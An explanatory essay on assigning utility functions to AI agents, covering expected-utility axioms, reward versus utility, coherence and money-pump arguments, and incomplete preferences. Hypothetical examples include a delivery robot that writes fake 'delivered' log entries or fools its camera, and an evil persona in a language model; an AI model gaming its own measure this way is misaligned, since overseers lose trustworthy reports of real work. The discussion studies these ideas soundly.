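# Assigning Utility Functions to AI Agents: Internal States, Inferred Objectives and How Systems Are Tested

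## What is a utility function, and what could make it independent of an agent's internal state?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. An agent is anything that acts on what it observes, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Economists have long described consumers and investors this way, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the same tool to describe what a system is trying to achieve. Developers who knew an AI system's utility function could predict much of what it would do in untested situations. Usually, however, they can observe a system's behaviour far more easily than they can inspect how it works. It therefore matters whether behaviour alone is enough to determine the utility function, and whether the function stays the same when the system's memory or role changes.

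### Basic terms

An *outcome* is one way things can turn out, described in as much detail as matters for the choice. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the outcomes might be that a parcel arrives on time, arrives late, or goes missing. A *preference* is a comparison between options. Many economists would say the robot prefers on-time to late delivery if it picks on-time delivery when it could have either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers mean something more, a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice. For a machine, the economists' definition is the safer starting point because it implies nothing about judgement or feeling.

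The robot's *internal state* is everything inside it that affects its next action, such as its map, its log of past deliveries and its battery reading. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a policy as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. A real robot keeps only a partial record of that history. If a technician wipes the log, the robot may take a different corridor, although nothing in the building has changed.

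Preferences also need to be distinguished from beliefs. Levine describes a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone will leave the pizza on the highway because of an error in its map, not in its goal.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The standard route from preferences to numbers is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A corridor that gets the parcel there on time nine times in ten, and otherwise loses it, is a lottery. The theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms:

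- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

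Independence is the least obvious of these. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first coin yields an apple on heads, the second yields a banana on heads, and both yield chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer to flip the first coin, whatever that chance is.

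Under the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. A function u represents the preferences if the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L's expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability) is at least M's.

The proof also shows how to find u. The worst outcome, a missing parcel, gets the number 0, and the best, on-time delivery, gets 1. The robot then chooses between certain late delivery and a gamble between those two extremes, with the odds varied until it is indifferent. Continuity ensures that such odds exist. If the robot is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of on-time delivery, late delivery has utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

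These numbers predict choices that nobody has yet offered the agent. Through corridor A, the parcel has a 50% chance of arriving on time and otherwise arrives late. Through corridor B, it has a 90% chance of arriving on time and is otherwise lost.

| Option | u | 10u + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel missing | 0 | 20 |
| Parcel late | 0.6 | 26 |
| Parcel on time | 1 | 30 |
| Corridor A (expected) | 0.8 | 28 |
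| Corridor B (expected) | 0.9 | 29 |

The robot takes corridor B, and it would make the same choice using the right-hand column. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which lottery has the highest expected utility, so preferences fix utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure equally well. Calling late delivery "60% as good" as on-time delivery is meaningless, since the figure would be 87% on the second scale. On both scales, though, the step from missing to late is one and a half times the step from late to on time, and that ratio can affect the robot's choice. If the utility of late delivery were 0.95, the order of the three outcomes would be unchanged, but corridor A would score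 0.975 and the robot should switch to it. Comparing two robots' utilities requires a further assumption, because each robot's scale has its own unit and zero point.

All this holds only for agents that satisfy the axioms, and people often do not. In a famous example from the French economist Maurice Allais, a draw among 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a lottery that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33 of those 34, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 lottery. The two choices differ only in the other 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both in the second. The independence axiom therefore requires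 anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the $2,400 lottery as well, so no utility function over the prizes fits the common pattern.

The other axioms also have critics. Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options. Some people reject continuity because they would not accept even a tiny chance of death in exchange for $10. The usual reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Defenders of transitivity point out that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it had at the start.

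### Utility and reward

Much AI research uses rewards instead of utilities. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of an agent's interaction with its environment. The delivery robot might receive 1 for each parcel it hands over and lose 0.01 for each second. The agent's *return* is the discounted sum of these numbers, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI agents, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to raise its expected return.

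A utility function assigns values to outcomes, and utility is not something the agent receives. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns chocolate ice cream a utility of 8. The agent is trying to get the chocolate, and "utility" only measures how strongly it pursues chocolate compared with other things.

One can often translate between utilities and rewards. Bowling and colleagues take whole histories as outcomes and define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, so the rewards sum to the utility. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so computing it may require a memory of the whole history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, which restricts how adding a step to a history can change the agent's preferences. For example, suppose a robot should bring one coffee to each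 of several desks, and a second cup at the same desk is worth nothing. Unless something in view distinguishes the second visit, such as a cup already on the desk, the latest step looks the same on both visits, so a reward based only on that step must also be the same.

The essay *Utility versus Reward function* shows that utility and reward functions are equivalent when the agent knows how many steps it will take. With no fixed end, however, some bounded utility functions have no matching reward function of the kind the essay constructs. One example is a utility function that assigns 1 if a robot never opens a certain door and 0 if it ever does. The robot can't earn the 1 at any finite time, because it could still open the door later.

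### Summary and mechanism

Suppose a second robot makes exactly the same choices as the first. The first robot's program stores the numbers 0, 0.6 and 1 and uses them to calculate expected utilities before it moves. The second robot's program contains no utilities, only a very long list of instructions of the form "if A and B are open, take B". The theorem assigns both robots the same utility function, u. In the first robot, u is also part of the mechanism, so changing the stored 0.6 to 0.95 makes the robot start using corridor A. Getting the same result from the second robot would require rewriting many instructions one by one.

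The theorem provides a utility function only as a summary of choices. As Arbital notes, an agent can behave consistently with a utility function without representing one. Economists and philosophers have argued about whether anything real corresponds to the summary. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) dispute the view of the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They argue that this view confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Palaeontologists, for example, have only fossils as evidence for their theories about animals.

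Dietrich and List borrow a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one from a bowl of three, and takes the small one when the large apple has gone. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. Politeness would explain them, but so would a complicated preference over pairs of apples and settings, and we cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. Dietrich and List argue that one explanation can still be right, since rival explanations may predict different choices in situations nobody has yet observed. The argument has some force for AI systems, because nobody observes a system's behaviour in all circumstances. However, it does not show that every agent with consistent choices has a utility function inside it, and the robot with the list of instructions is an example of one that has none.

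### Three meanings of "independent of internal state"

The phrase can describe the method of assigning a utility function, the agent it is assigned to, or the things it ranks. A claim that is true in one sense may be false in another.

A method is independent of internal state if it assigns the same utility function to any two systems that behave the same way in all circumstances, whatever their mechanisms. This property is called *implementation invariance*, a term that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) applies to methods that credit a neural network's output to parts of its input. Such a method should treat two networks alike if their outputs are equal for all inputs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction has the property if preferences are simply choices, because it then uses nothing else. A method that looks for utilities in the program lacks it, since it would find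 a utility function in the first delivery robot and none in the second. Looking inside can still be useful to someone planning to modify a system, because systems with the same behaviour can respond differently to changes. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that answer every question in modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) correctly and with the same confidence. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single rule. Changing one stored answer need not affect any other, while changing the rule affects many answers together.

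Independence can also be a property of the agent. An agent has *state-independent preferences* if its preferences over outcomes stay the same when its memory, context or persona (the character a language model is playing) changes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes a single set of preferences as given and does not address whether they will change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had a model, Gemma-3-27B, choose between pairs of tasks and computed a utility for each task from the choices. The model answered as its default helpful assistant when it had no persona prompt, and as an evil persona when prompted to. Tasks with high utility for one tended to have low utility for the other. A single utility function for the model would therefore misdescribe at least one of these characters, even though the underlying network was the same.

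Some apparent failures are easier to repair. The delivery robot may prefer the parcel room when its battery is full and the charging dock when its battery is nearly empty. This apparent change of preference disappears if the outcomes include the battery level, as in "at the dock with a low battery" and "at the dock with a full battery", because a single fixed ranking then covers both cases. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) makes this point about hunger, which a modeller can treat as part of the environment by moving the boundary between agent and environment. However, the utility function now ranks conditions of the robot itself, and a modeller who redescribes outcomes freely enough can fit a utility function to anything. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that in this extreme case the model no longer makes any substantive prediction.

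A utility function may rank only states of the outside world, such as where the parcels are, or it may rank states of the agent. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of "delivered" entries in its own log. It can get high utility by writing entries without ever leaving the parcel room. Its preferences are stable, so it passes the test of state-independence, but it is useless for delivering parcels. A commenter on *Utility versus Reward function* draws the same distinction between an agent that maximises the expected value of its utility function and one that maximises its own belief about that value, which it could do by editing its memory.

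Gershman proposes a less perverse example, an agent that seeks positive surprise. Its objective is the value it can obtain minus the value it expects, so a maze loses its appeal once the agent has learned the way out. Two such agents can value the same maze differently if only one of them has been in it before.

A utility function that ranks only the outside world can still depend on the past if each outcome is a whole history of the world. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel in an office. By evening, the office may look the same whether the robot was polite or knocked someone over on the way, with the only difference left in the robot's memory. A utility function over histories can rank these two cases differently without using that memory.

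### Why trained networks raise the question

Most of this matters little in practice for the robot with three stored numbers, because its programmer can look them up. A neural network, by contrast, consists of a very large set of numerical weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Developers choose the training data and, in reinforcement learning, the reward function, but nobody writes down what the finished system should prefer. Developers also cannot assume that the system has adopted the reward as its goal. Levine notes that it often does not, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training, and that no theory yet predicts a system's effective utility function from how developers trained it.

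Examining a system's internal state is also hard. According to Levine, even the engineers who design these systems can often follow their reasoning only through the text a model writes while it works on a problem, and newer models increasingly reason without writing anything. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that researchers might find a pattern inside a language model and show that altering it changes the model's behavior, yet still have no human concept for what the pattern represents.

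## Can any system be described as maximising a utility function?

Any system can be described as maximising a utility function if the function can depend on the system's whole history or on its own actions. The function only has to assign a high number to whatever the system does and a low number to everything else. The interesting question is which restrictions on the function would make such a description informative.

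### The twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection well known with the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let π(h) be the action the robot takes after history h, and assume for now that its policy is not random. The following function ranks complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one π would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise.

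The robot's expected utility is 1 however the environment behaves. No policy can score higher, and any policy with some chance of acting differently scores lower. The robot therefore maximises U perfectly. The same construction works for a chess program or a rock, because it uses only the system's policy.

A simpler version, which adds up one point for each matching step, works only if the system can't affect how long it keeps running. If twitching will carry the robot off a table at step ten and break it, the robot could hold still once, lose one point and go on earning points afterwards, so twitching would no longer maximise the total. U avoids this problem because a single departure from π loses all the utility.

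For a random policy, U can give 1 to histories that contain only actions the system might take. The system is then optimal, but so is any other policy that takes only those actions. A robot that twitches left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time scores the same as one that always twitches left, so U no longer captures how likely each action is.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues make a similar but more hopeful argument in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). If there is at least one possible history in which an agent behaves as its user intends, they argue, then some reward function has optimal policies that produce only such histories. This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but it is little help in finding one, because writing the function down this way requires already knowing which histories are acceptable.

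A system that maximises expected utility need not be *goal-directed*, meaning that it consistently acts to make certain outcomes more likely, since the twitching robot also maximises expected utility. Shah was responding to an argument that a very capable AI would avoid patterns of choice that leave it worse off for certain (the money-pump arguments, which the next section examines) and would therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility. People concluded from this that it would be goal-directed, and dangerous if its goals were slightly wrong. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence, which roughly means satisfying the axioms, is consistent with any history of behaviour. Advanced AI may still turn out to be goal-directed, but the case for expecting it needs a further premise about how people build such systems or what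 their preferences are about.

The common choices in the Allais example from the previous section conflict with utility theory only if the outcomes are sums of money. Suppose instead that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as a separate and worse outcome than winning nothing in the second choice. Let $2,500 have utility 1, $2,400 have 0.97, ordinary nothing have 0, and nothing after turning down the certain money have −1. In the first choice, the certain $2,400 has an expected utility of 0.97 and the lottery has 0.33 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.97 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.9602. In the second, the $2,400 lottery has 0.34 × 0.97 = 0.3298 and the $2,500 lottery has 0.33. Choosing the certain $2,400 in the first case and the $2,500 lottery in the second, as people commonly do, therefore maximises expected utility.

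Adding one variable to a utility function is often enough to make it fit a system's choices. For example, if the value of money can vary freely with the date, no two choices made on different dates can conflict.

### A machine that goes in circles

Whether a system can be described as maximising a utility function depends on what the function may rank. For example, a machine might have a memory with three possible states, A, B and C. At each step it can stay in its current state or move to either of the others, and it always moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A.

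Suppose first that utility depends only on the memory state. The machine moves from A to B when it could have stayed, so B must be at least as good as A. By the same reasoning, C is at least as good as B, and A is at least as good as C, so all three must have the same utility. This still holds if the machine looks further ahead, because if one state were worse than another, the machine would do better to avoid it. A function that gives every state the same utility permits the cycle, but it also permits every other pattern of movement.

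Now let utility depend on the memory state and the action together:

| Current memory state | Go to (or stay in) A | Go to (or stay in) B | Go to (or stay in) C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The machine earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less. But the table only restates the three rules of the machine's program as nine numbers, and nobody could have filled it in without knowing those rules.

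A clock can replace the memory state if one observes only a single run. A function that gives 1 to being in B at step one, in C at step two, in A at step three, and so on, fits the machine perfectly if the machine starts in A. If the machine starts in B, it will be in C at step one and score 0. Runs from different starting points can therefore expose a conflict that a single run of any length would not.

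Whether the machine maximises a utility function therefore depends on what the function takes as input. The machine maximises no utility function of memory states alone, except a constant one, but it does maximise a utility function of memory state and action together.

### Four things a utility function can rank

Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts the possible kinds of utility function. The framework assumes a clean boundary between an agent and its environment and models their interaction as a loop. The environment's state produces an observation, which updates the agent's internal state. The internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can rank environment states, observations, internal states or actions.

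| Utility ranks | Xu and Hubinger's example | What a delivery robot of this type would value |
|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | An agent that maximises the number of paperclips | Parcels on the right desks |
| Observations | A bot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality | Camera images of parcels on desks |
| Internal states | A meditation bot that cares only about inner peace | "Delivered" entries in its log |
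| Actions | A bot that just wants to twitch | The motion of handing something over |

A utility function can also be over internal states and actions together. The three-state machine has a utility function of this kind, and so does a question-answering system that values different answers to different questions.

For Xu and Hubinger, an agent's type depends on its mechanism, because they have in mind agents that explicitly represent a utility function and maximise it. An agent's behaviour usually does not determine its type. They illustrate this with Alice, whose utility function ranks states of the environment. She learns about the environment only through observation, so a utility function over observations can reproduce her choices. It needs a special case to match her refusal to enter a perfect virtual reality, such as a very low value for the observation of entering one. Observations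 affect her choices only by changing her internal state, so a function over internal states can also reproduce them. That function needs a special case to match her refusal to take drugs that would alter her mind directly, such as a very low value for the state of having decided to take them.

The general argument is that one can always describe an agent by listing the actions it would take given its observations and internal states, and then construct utility functions of several types that produce the same list. Xu and Hubinger are not sure what assumptions this requires. The types are even harder to tell apart when the agent doesn't know all its options. A delivery robot that values camera images of delivered parcels will act just like one that values the deliveries themselves until it discovers that it can fool the camera.

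Behaviour does sometimes rule out a type of utility function. Suppose a world contains only a switch, which an agent can toggle or leave alone. If an optimal agent always toggles it, Xu and Hubinger infer that the agent's utility does not depend on the environment alone, since it would otherwise leave the switch in the better position. They set aside the case where both positions are equally good. The inference also requires each position's value to stay the same over time, although their notation allows it to vary. An agent that valued "up" at even-numbered steps and "down" at odd-numbered ones would toggle forever if the switch were up at step zero.

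Loops give similar evidence. If an agent could stay in its current internal state but keeps cycling through the same states, as the three-state machine does, its utility cannot depend on internal states alone. An agent that takes different actions at different times, with the same actions always available, cannot have a utility function over actions alone. Both results again assume that the utility function does not rate everything equally or change with time. Xu and Hubinger also hold that a loop of internal states and actions rules out utility functions over state-action pairs. As stated, this is too strong, because the three-state machine repeats the same pairs forever and the table above makes that behaviour uniquely optimal.

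### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Xu and Hubinger propose choosing among the remaining candidates by simplicity, and they draw a comparison with finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol it reads, while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts a string if any possible path ends in acceptance. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, so testing with strings cannot reveal which kind a machine is.

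The equivalent deterministic automaton can be far larger, though. A nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states to accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, while a deterministic one needs 1,024. Xu and Hubinger would call a machine nondeterministic if that is the simpler way to describe it. Similarly, they would say that Alice values the environment, because the other descriptions need special cases for virtual reality and drugs.

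Simplicity can't always determine which utility function to assign to a system. A thermostat could be said to value a certain room temperature, although it responds only to the small region around its sensor. It could also be said to value a certain sensor reading or a certain internal state. In a basic thermostat, these two functions are equally simple because each reading corresponds to exactly one internal state. A fourth option is that it values heating when it is cold and cooling when it is warm. Xu and Hubinger find the room-temperature and heating-and-cooling descriptions strained and see no reason to prefer one of the remaining two over the other.

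The idea also suggests a response to the twitching robot. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the actual consequences of the object's behaviour and 0 to any others. But he argues that if it is a good idea to model an agent as an expected utility maximiser, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it.

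One test of whether it is a good idea to describe a system with a utility function is whether the function shortens the description of its behaviour. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to choose between and infinitely many lotteries, but if an agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe its preferences over all of them. The function U for an arbitrary policy is no shorter than the policy, because writing it down means writing down the policy. Even a short utility function may not shorten the description. For example, "twitching is worth 1 and everything else 0" is no shorter than "it always twitches".

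The result of this test depends on the language in which the descriptions are written. Translating a description from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most the length of the translating program, but that may be more than the difference in length between two rival descriptions. Xu and Hubinger concede that they do not yet know which measure of complexity to use. Researchers have since proposed numerical measures of goal-directedness, which a later section covers.

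### Restricting utility to the final state

A stricter remedy is to restrict in advance what the utility function may rank. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell allow value only on the state of the world at some final time, so the agent receives no reward along the way. They use a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The policy may depend on the time and the current state.

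The theorem identifies policies that are optimal only if all final states are equally good. Suppose a robot can move from any room in an office to any other at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in the parcel room, it stays there although it could go to the kitchen, so the parcel room must be at least as good a place to end up. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there too, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the parcel room. The two rooms must therefore be equally good, and the same holds for every other pair. The function U from the triviality argument fits this policy, but no ranking that puts some final rooms above others does.

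The proof works backwards from the last step. Let V(s, t) be the best final value the agent can reach from state s at time t. At the last step, V(s, t) is the value of s. At earlier steps, it is the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach next. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the largest V.

Now suppose that two states can each lead to X or Y at the next step, and the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. For the policy to be optimal, V(X) must be at least V(Y) and V(Y) at least V(X), so the two are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from X and from Y must then be equally good. If a chain of such equalities links every final state, all of them have the same value. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must be equal and rank the groups by the policy's choices. Those choices contain no cycles, since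 a cycle would have merged the groups, so the ranking gives values for which the policy is optimal.

The result also covers nearly optimal agents. If a policy comes within a small amount ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice between two states implies that their values differ by at most about ε. Wentworth and Lorell also allow occasional rewards along the way, provided that long stretches have none. They agree that if rewards can be chosen freely at every step, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial function. In their view, consistency is a substantive requirement when an agent acts now to influence something far in the future. An agent that violates it may still be maximising something, but mostly something close to the present.

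The theorem depends heavily on how one describes states. Commenters on the post discussed a building where a visitor can reach prize room A or B from either the front or side door. If a state records only where the visitor is, no informative values for the rooms can justify choosing A from the front door and B from the side door. If a state also records which door they used, "in room A via the front door" and "in room A via the side door" are different outcomes, and that policy can be optimal. More generally, if no two paths ever lead to the same state, every path is the best way to reach the state at its end.

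One commenter notes that the laws of physics preserve information about the past at the most detailed level. A preference for never using one's little finger could therefore be a hugely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. The theorem has force only when states are described more coarsely, such as by which desk each parcel is on, and choosing that description means making a substantive assumption about what the agent cares about. Wentworth replied that the setting also requires the agent to observe the entire state, which no real agent can do at the most detailed level.

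Partial observation is the more serious limitation for AI systems. Wentworth and Lorell can extend their proof to random state changes, but they say it fails completely when the current state is uncertain. Their agent remembers only what is recorded in the state of the world. The theorem as it stands does not cover a delivery robot with a private log, or a language model that sees only the text in front of it.

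A restriction of this kind works only if the agent's actions affect its expected utility for every function in the permitted class. Someone who cares only about the denominator of a bank balance, written as a fraction in lowest terms, has an odd but genuine utility function. It would matter little for ordinary purchases but a great deal for a choice between gambles that multiply the balance by various fractions. This condition is not sufficient, however. The class of all functions built like U satisfies it, because a wrong action lowers expected utility for each of them, yet every policy is optimal for some function in the class. To exclude anything, the class must also leave at least one policy that is optimal for none of its members. Wentworth and Lorell's class meets this requirement once it leaves out the constant function.

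The modeller chooses the class of utility functions, and the agent need not have one from that class. The theorem therefore does not refute Shah's point. It shows that an agent that cares only about final states must behave consistently in a demanding sense, but not that any such agent exists.

### Pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be consistent but objects to what people infer from this. Her first objection is that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, whereas forecasting AI behaviour requires judging probability. Even if a consistent agent could behave in any way, some behaviours may be much more likely than others.

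Her second objection is that an observer may be able to rationalise behaviour that is inconsistent with the agent's actual preferences. She imagines an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The bot then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and after that a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership that excludes mornings. Some utility function fits this sequence, perhaps one that values conversations with the gym's sales bot. But if the bot's mechanism favours a better membership and more money for the user, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then the bot is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

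Grace recognises that "actual preferences" may sound suspect if preferences are just patterns of choice. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are motionless, but the second will probably drive off once the couple resolves the disagreement.

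The comparison is persuasive, but further behaviour would reveal the difference, as it would with Dietrich and List's rival explanations. The cars will do different things later, and they would probably also respond differently if someone suggested a beach with a mountain behind it. The example therefore does not show that systems that behave identically in all circumstances can have different preferences.

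She describes three ways inconsistency might decrease. An agent may revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process may favour more consistent versions, or consistent agents may outcompete others. She works through only the first and expects the other two to be similar. She guesses that reform will usually leave an agent's preferences close to where they started. An agent that trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to acquire a taste for one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, so it will pursue whatever it already favoured more effectively. On this account, the twitching robot remains possible, but few agents would become like it through reform.

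Training gives the second route some support. If developers reward a robot for the number of parcels it delivers, they will tend to remove policies that send it round in circles, even though some utility function over histories ranks circling highest. Because training grades outcomes, it supplies a version of the premise that Shah found missing. But this support comes from how developers train systems, so its strength depends on what they reward and how well the resulting behaviour carries over to new situations.

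Grace does not claim that the pressure is strong. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years, and she doubts that an inconsistent agent should always want to reform by its own standards. The argument also has little relevance to a system that has nothing like preferences. The delivery robot that runs on a long list of instructions would have no internal reason to correct two that contradict each other, although its owners might have a reason if the contradiction led to lost parcels.

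## Must a capable agent keep the same preferences when its hidden state changes?

The usual argument that a capable agent must keep the same preferences is that a trader could otherwise persuade it to make a series of trades that leave it worse off than when it started, which a capable agent would presumably avoid. This argument works against some unstable preferences but not others, including those of agents whose choices depend on what they already hold or what they turned down earlier.

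### Paying to go in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 who can have one of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs $500. But the professor prefers C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The professor starts with A. The dean charges $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start this *money pump* again.

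The simple version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A professor who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. At the third offer, the professor would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A minus a payment, which the professor likes less than C. So the professor accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps C.

In Gustafsson's stronger version, the dean asks for the money first, offering to let the professor keep A for a fee and end the discussion. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B, and if the professor refuses again, the dean offers C. A professor who refuses all three offers keeps A for free. At the last step, the professor would take C over A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A minus the fee,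 so the professor pays the fee if it is small. Looking ahead has led the professor to pay for a contract that could have been kept for free. With a longer series of offers, the loss can exceed $1,000,000.

A change of hidden state can cause a similar loss even if the agent's preferences contain no cycle at any one moment. Suppose a timer inside a delivery robot switches its preferences, so that it pays a supplier $1 each morning to exchange a heavy battery for a light one and $1 each evening to change back. The $2 a day may be a fair price if light batteries suit the robot's daytime work and heavy ones suit its night work, but it is wasted if both do the same job equally well at all hours. An observer can't tell which is the case from the trades alone.

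### What the coherence argument assumes

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that people commonly build on such examples:

1. Unless expected utility theory can represent an agent's choices, the agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
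3. Therefore, expected utility theory can represent the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems.

Even if this succeeds, we can conclude that preferences are independent of internal state only if we also assume that the utility function ranks nothing but outcomes in the world. As the previous section showed, the function could rank histories, actions or internal states.

The second premise is a forecast that may be too strong. A commenter on Thornley's essay suggests that a highly intelligent system might find that complete preferences over all trades take too much computation, and accept some gaps. Developers also have little reason to remove a pattern that exposes an agent to losses if nobody is in a position to inflict them.

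Thornley's main target is the first premise. Writers on AI safety have often said that theorems establish it, but the theorems they cite prove other things:

| Result | What it shows | Why it does not establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents that satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximised expected utility | They do not mention losses or dominated strategies |
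| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It does not mention preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

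Some commenters objected to Thornley's title because these are real theorems and concern coherence in a looser sense. Thornley accepts that use of the label but points out that there is still no theorem supporting the first premise.

Money pumps might support the premise instead, though they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's pumps against violations of transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can compare any two options. The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, in a passage that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes.

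### A committee whose members can each say no

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent with incomplete preferences. It prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would make either trade if it were free. The agent's preferences contain no cycle, so no trader can money-pump it by charging it for a series of trades that returns it to the pizza it started with.

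No ordinary utility function over the four pizzas fits these choices. If pepperoni had the higher number, the agent would give up mushroom for it, and if the numbers were equal, it would not mind swapping. A weaker kind of function only has to agree with the preferences the agent does have. Giving cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3 would work, but so would exchanging the 1 and the 2. Wentworth objects that this treats the comparison between pepperoni and mushroom as an undiscovered fact, when the agent may just be disposed to keep what it has.

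He proposes describing the agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. One member assigns utility 1 to any pizza with pepperoni and 0 to any other, and the other does the same for mushrooms. The pizzas have these pairs of utilities: cheese (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both (1, 1). The committee accepts a trade only if neither number falls. It will trade cheese for any other pizza, and a one-topping pizza for the one with both, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom.

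A committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizza agent. The members need not correspond to separate parts of the agent, since the construction uses only its choices.

The veto matters because a group that decides by majority can have cyclic preferences even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose three company directors rank three projects from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the same cycle as Gustafsson's professor has.

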